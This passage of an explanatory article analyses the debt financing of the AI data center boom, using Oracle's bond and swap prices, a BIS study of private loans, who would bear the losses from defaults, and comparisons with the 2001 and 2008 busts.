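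A reader can check for this by comparing the swap with the bond. If Treasuries of similar maturity yielded about 5% in early December, Oracle's 2031 bonds had a spread of about 3.5 percentage points, close to the 3.85% price of the swap. Bond investors were asking for nearly as much as swap sellers, so hedging by banks can't fully explain the swap's price.

The amount of debt for sale also affects its price. 董 reports that in about a week in October, borrowers were seeking more than $150 billion for AI chips. AI companies' bonds made up 5.8% of worldwide bond sales in 2026, up from 1.9% the year before. A fund that already holds plenty of Oracle's debt will want a better price to take more, even if its opinion of Oracle hasn't changed.

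### The Bank for International Settlements study

Private loans rarely trade, so their prices are harder to see. The best public evidence comes from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), published in January by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a research and banking institution owned by central banks. The paper uses loan records from the data company PitchBook to compare private loans to AI companies with private loans to other borrowers.

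| Average private loan | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spread above the benchmark rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Length | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share of loans with collateral | 46% | 48% |

The difference in spreads was statistically insignificant, even after the economists accounted for each loan's size, length and collateral and for the borrower's age and location. They interpret this to mean that private lenders consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers.

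An extra 0.1 percentage points of interest compensates lenders for very little extra risk. If a lender loses 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults, the extra interest covers 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17 percentage points of additional default risk a year. That is fewer than two extra defaults a year among 1,000 loans. If AI borrowers were 2 percentage points more likely to default each year, lenders would need 1.2 points of extra interest to compensate.

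According to Webindia123, Palihapitiya said of the figures that lenders might be underestimating the risk, stock investors might be overestimating future profits, or both. The study makes nearly the same point, contrasting ordinary loan prices with very high share prices. But both sets of prices can be right. If a company may either fail or become enormous, shareholders can reasonably pay a lot for its shares because they get most of the gains if it succeeds, while its lenders get only their interest however well it does.

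Better collateral could also justify the price. A loan with a 5% yearly chance of default and a 60% loss if it defaults costs the lender 3% a year on average. If chips and contracts reduced the loss to 40%, the chance of default could rise to 7.5% at the same cost. The study offers little support for this explanation, since AI loans were slightly less likely than others to have collateral. However, it records only whether a loan has collateral, and a lender with a claim on rent from Meta is much safer than one with a claim on old servers.

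The larger difficulty is that the study counts as an AI company every borrower that PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, which must include many software firms that have never built a data center. Some of the loans also use the London Interbank Offered Rate as their benchmark. Lenders had mostly stopped using that rate for dollar loans by mid-2023, so the averages probably include loans from before the present boom. The finding is decent evidence that private lenders hadn't singled out technology borrowers as unusually risky. It is very little evidence of whether they charge enough interest on data center loans in 2026, and CoreWeave's two interest rates suggest that lenders now distinguish between AI borrowers.

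### Following a loss to the people who bear it

Shareholders lose first when a borrower fails. After that, the loss depends on who holds the debt and whether they borrowed to buy it.

Bond funds hold much of the publicly traded AI debt. Oracle has more bonds in Bloomberg's main index of US investment-grade corporate bonds than any other company outside finance, so almost anyone with a broad bond fund has lent to it. The direct loss from an Oracle default would be modest. Its bonds equal about 1% of the US corporate bond market, so a default that cost bondholders 60% would take roughly 0.6% off a fund that held the whole market in proportion.

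Forced selling could spread the damage further. After another downgrade, funds that track the index would have to sell Oracle's bonds at whatever price they could get. Junk bond funds would be the natural buyers, but they have less money and already own a lot of AI debt. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations discussion, describes a second kind of forced sale, in which an investor who has lost money on one investment and needs cash sells whatever is easiest to sell. The price of an unrelated bond can then fall too.

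Private credit funds are harder to judge. Aldasoro and colleagues found that about 20% of them had lent to AI companies, and that these loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. If a fifth of the loans defaulted and lost 60% of their value, the average fund would lose 0.6% of its portfolio. But if the 5% average includes the 80% of funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about a quarter of their lending there and would lose 3%. If one of those funds had also borrowed as much as its investors put in, the investors would lose 6% of their money.

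Most of these funds lock up investors' money for four to eight years, so investors can't start a run on them. But funds sold to individuals usually allow withdrawals every quarter, commonly up to a total of about 5% of the fund. If investors ask for 15%, each gets a third of what they requested and has to wait for the rest. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell loans at whatever price it can get, but it leaves people without money they may need. It also gives nervous investors a reason to ask early, before a queue forms.

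A fund's own lenders can force sales even when its investors can't leave. Suppose a fund lends out $100 million from investors and $100 million from a bank, and the loans it made lose 20% of their value, or $40 million. The investors' stake falls to $60 million, but the fund still owes the bank $100 million. If the bank insists that the debt not exceed the stake, and buyers will pay only 90% of what the loans are now worth, the fund has to sell $50 million of loans for $45 million to repay part of its debt. Its investors have lost $45 million, and the bank hasn't lost anything. The low sale price may force other funds to mark down similar loans.

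Insurers buy long-dated AI debt because they owe their customers payments far into the future. In March, BIS officials Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov said off-balance-sheet deals were increasing insurers' and private credit funds' exposure to the hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). An insurer can wait out a fall in prices, but a permanent loss reduces its capital. If it has $10 of capital for every $100 of assets, a 3% loss on its assets uses up 30% of that capital.

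Pension funds hold the same debt through bond funds and private credit funds. If a pension promises a fixed income, the employer has to make up any shortfall, or taxpayers do if the employer is a government. In a retirement account without such a promise, the saver takes the loss. These savers would probably lose far more on shares than on bonds. Slok points out that the ten largest companies make up 40% of the S&P 500 and that AI has driven most of the index's recent returns.

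Banks are the last to take losses in many of these chains, because a fund's investors absorb them first. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, the BIS officials' note, warns that banks also provide credit lines to the special-purpose vehicles that own data centers. Banks could be hurt if a vehicle can't refinance a loan, private lenders pull back at the same time, or guarantees come due.

### 2001 and 2008 compared

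Two earlier busts give some idea of how bad the losses could get. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed to lay far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. The largest failure, WorldCom's in 2002, involved about $41 billion of debt. Without adjusting for inflation, that is a little less than CoreWeave owed in September 2026. In 2008, defaults on American mortgages brought down or crippled several of the world's biggest financial firms.

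| | Telecom, 2001 | Mortgages, 2008 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fiber investment peaked at about 1.2% of US output | About $1.3 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2007 | $1.1 trillion of public debt; data center investment about 1% of US output, perhaps 3% at its peak |
| Lenders' borrowing | Mostly modest | Assets more than 30 times capital at some investment banks | About 10 times at banks; private credit funds' debt is one to two times their capital |
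| Collateral | Cable that lasts for decades | Houses, whose prices fell by about a quarter | Buildings, and chips that lose about half their value in three years |
| Main holders | Shareholders, bond funds, equipment suppliers and some banks | Banks, insurers and funds that relied on short-term borrowing | Bond funds, insurers, private credit funds and the banks behind them |

Slok's figures for fiber, data centers and lenders' borrowing make AI look larger than the telecom boom, while Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS found AI investment only half as large as the boom of the 1990s. But Slok compares data centers with fiber alone, and the BIS economists compare data centers and chip factories with the rise in all spending on information technology. The BIS economists also used figures from mid-2025, and spending has grown a great deal since.

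AI debt is now about as large as subprime mortgage debt was, but subprime lending did so much harm mainly because of how the firms exposed to it had borrowed, not because of its size. A firm whose assets are 30 times its capital loses all of that capital if the assets fall by a little over 3%, while a fund that has borrowed twice its capital can withstand a fall of up to a third. The investment banks of 2008 also had to renew much of their borrowing every day, so they could run out of cash before anyone knew how large the losses were.

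AI chips are worse collateral than the assets behind the telecom and housing busts. Cheap fiber from bankrupt companies carried internet traffic for many years, and people still live in houses that went through foreclosure in 2009, but a chip that sits idle for three years permanently loses half its value. This makes AI lending more like telecom lending in who would suffer, but lenders would lose more on each failed loan.

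The end of the spending may harm the economy more than lenders' losses would. Across the earlier investment booms in the BIS study, growth fell by more than one percentage point on average when the boom ended. The largest drop followed the 1990s technology boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy.

### Whether the losses would stay contained

Official warnings in 2026 began cautiously. At the Federal Reserve's January meeting, a few participants said that AI financing in "opaque private markets warranted monitoring", according to minutes quoted in Invezz's *Nvidia, Meta, Tesla are worth trillions, but who funds this AI boom?* (2026). By May, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates regulators internationally), the European Central Bank and the Bank of England had also begun to flag the problem, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Fund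 managers were blunter in a Bank of America survey from the summer, in which almost 40% named the hyperscalers' spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

None of these institutions was predicting a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to financial stability "moderate". But they wrote when insuring Oracle's debt cost less than half what it does now. Much of officials' concern was that they couldn't see the debt clearly, so their calm judgments deserve less weight than usual.

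Slok makes the fullest case that losses would be contained. He is "much, much less worried" than he would be about a repeat of 2008, because today's lenders have borrowed far less and because insurers fund themselves with annuities that last 20 or 30 years rather than overnight deposits. A rough calculation supports his view. If a fifth of the $1.1 trillion of debt in the Federal Reserve's figure defaulted, and lenders lost 60% of that fifth, they would lose $132 billion, or about 0.4% of a year's US output. The losses would be spread over several years, and many of the lenders could afford them.

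Slok's employer, Apollo, earns money from this lending and took part in all three of the large chip financings that 董 describes. Slok still acknowledges weak points: he says everything depends on lending standards, and that the data center buildout is growing faster than fiber or housing did, so a reversal could also be larger. Hedge funds also hold almost 10% of US Treasury bonds, bought with borrowed money, and a shock from AI could force them to sell.

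His argument has two gaps. First, it compares how much banks and funds borrow but leaves out the borrowing by the projects they lend to. Lenders supplied over 90% of the money for Meta's Hyperion data center, for example, so a fund with modest debts of its own may hold loans with almost no equity beneath them to absorb losses. Second, long-term funding doesn't always protect an insurer. The insurance group AIG needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve in September 2008, mainly because its trading partners, rather than its annuity customers, demanded cash as the market turned against it.

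Losses could also occur at the same time. Steven Kohlenstein, who manages bond portfolios at T. Rowe Price, told reporters that risk was concentrating in a small group of companies that all depend on the same AI investment cycle.

Slok is probably right that a wave of AI defaults wouldn't destroy the banking system the way mortgage defaults nearly did. It could still cause a recession, mostly through falling share prices and canceled construction.

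### Would governments step in?

The argument over a government rescue started before prices fell. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some borrowing for chips, then withdrew the idea within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, who hosts a podcast with Palihapitiya and was then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any that failed.

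Sacks's reasoning fits the telecom precedent well. WorldCom's network kept running through its bankruptcy, while its shareholders lost everything and its bondholders lost most of their money. A data center can change owners in the same way. If the government rescued its lenders, taxpayers would cover the losses on loans whose interest had gone to private investors, and future lenders would be less careful.

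Some people nevertheless expect the government to help, because it wants the buildout to continue. Mallaby notes that AI investment is supporting the economy and that the administration says it wants to beat China at AI. The Treasury has already become involved in a small way. In August, after long-term interest rates rose, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and announced that the government would buy back some of its own.

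Support for the debt market as a whole is more likely than a rescue of any one borrower. In 2020 the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds, including those of companies that had just lost their investment-grade ratings. It bought only about $14 billion, but the offer alone did much to revive the market. A similar program would help Oracle if a downgrade set off forced sales of its bonds. It would help much less with a neocloud's bonds that were already junk, or with a private loan that never trades.

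Investors don't appear to be counting on any of this. If they were confident that the government would protect Oracle's lenders, they wouldn't pay 3.85% a year to insure against its default.
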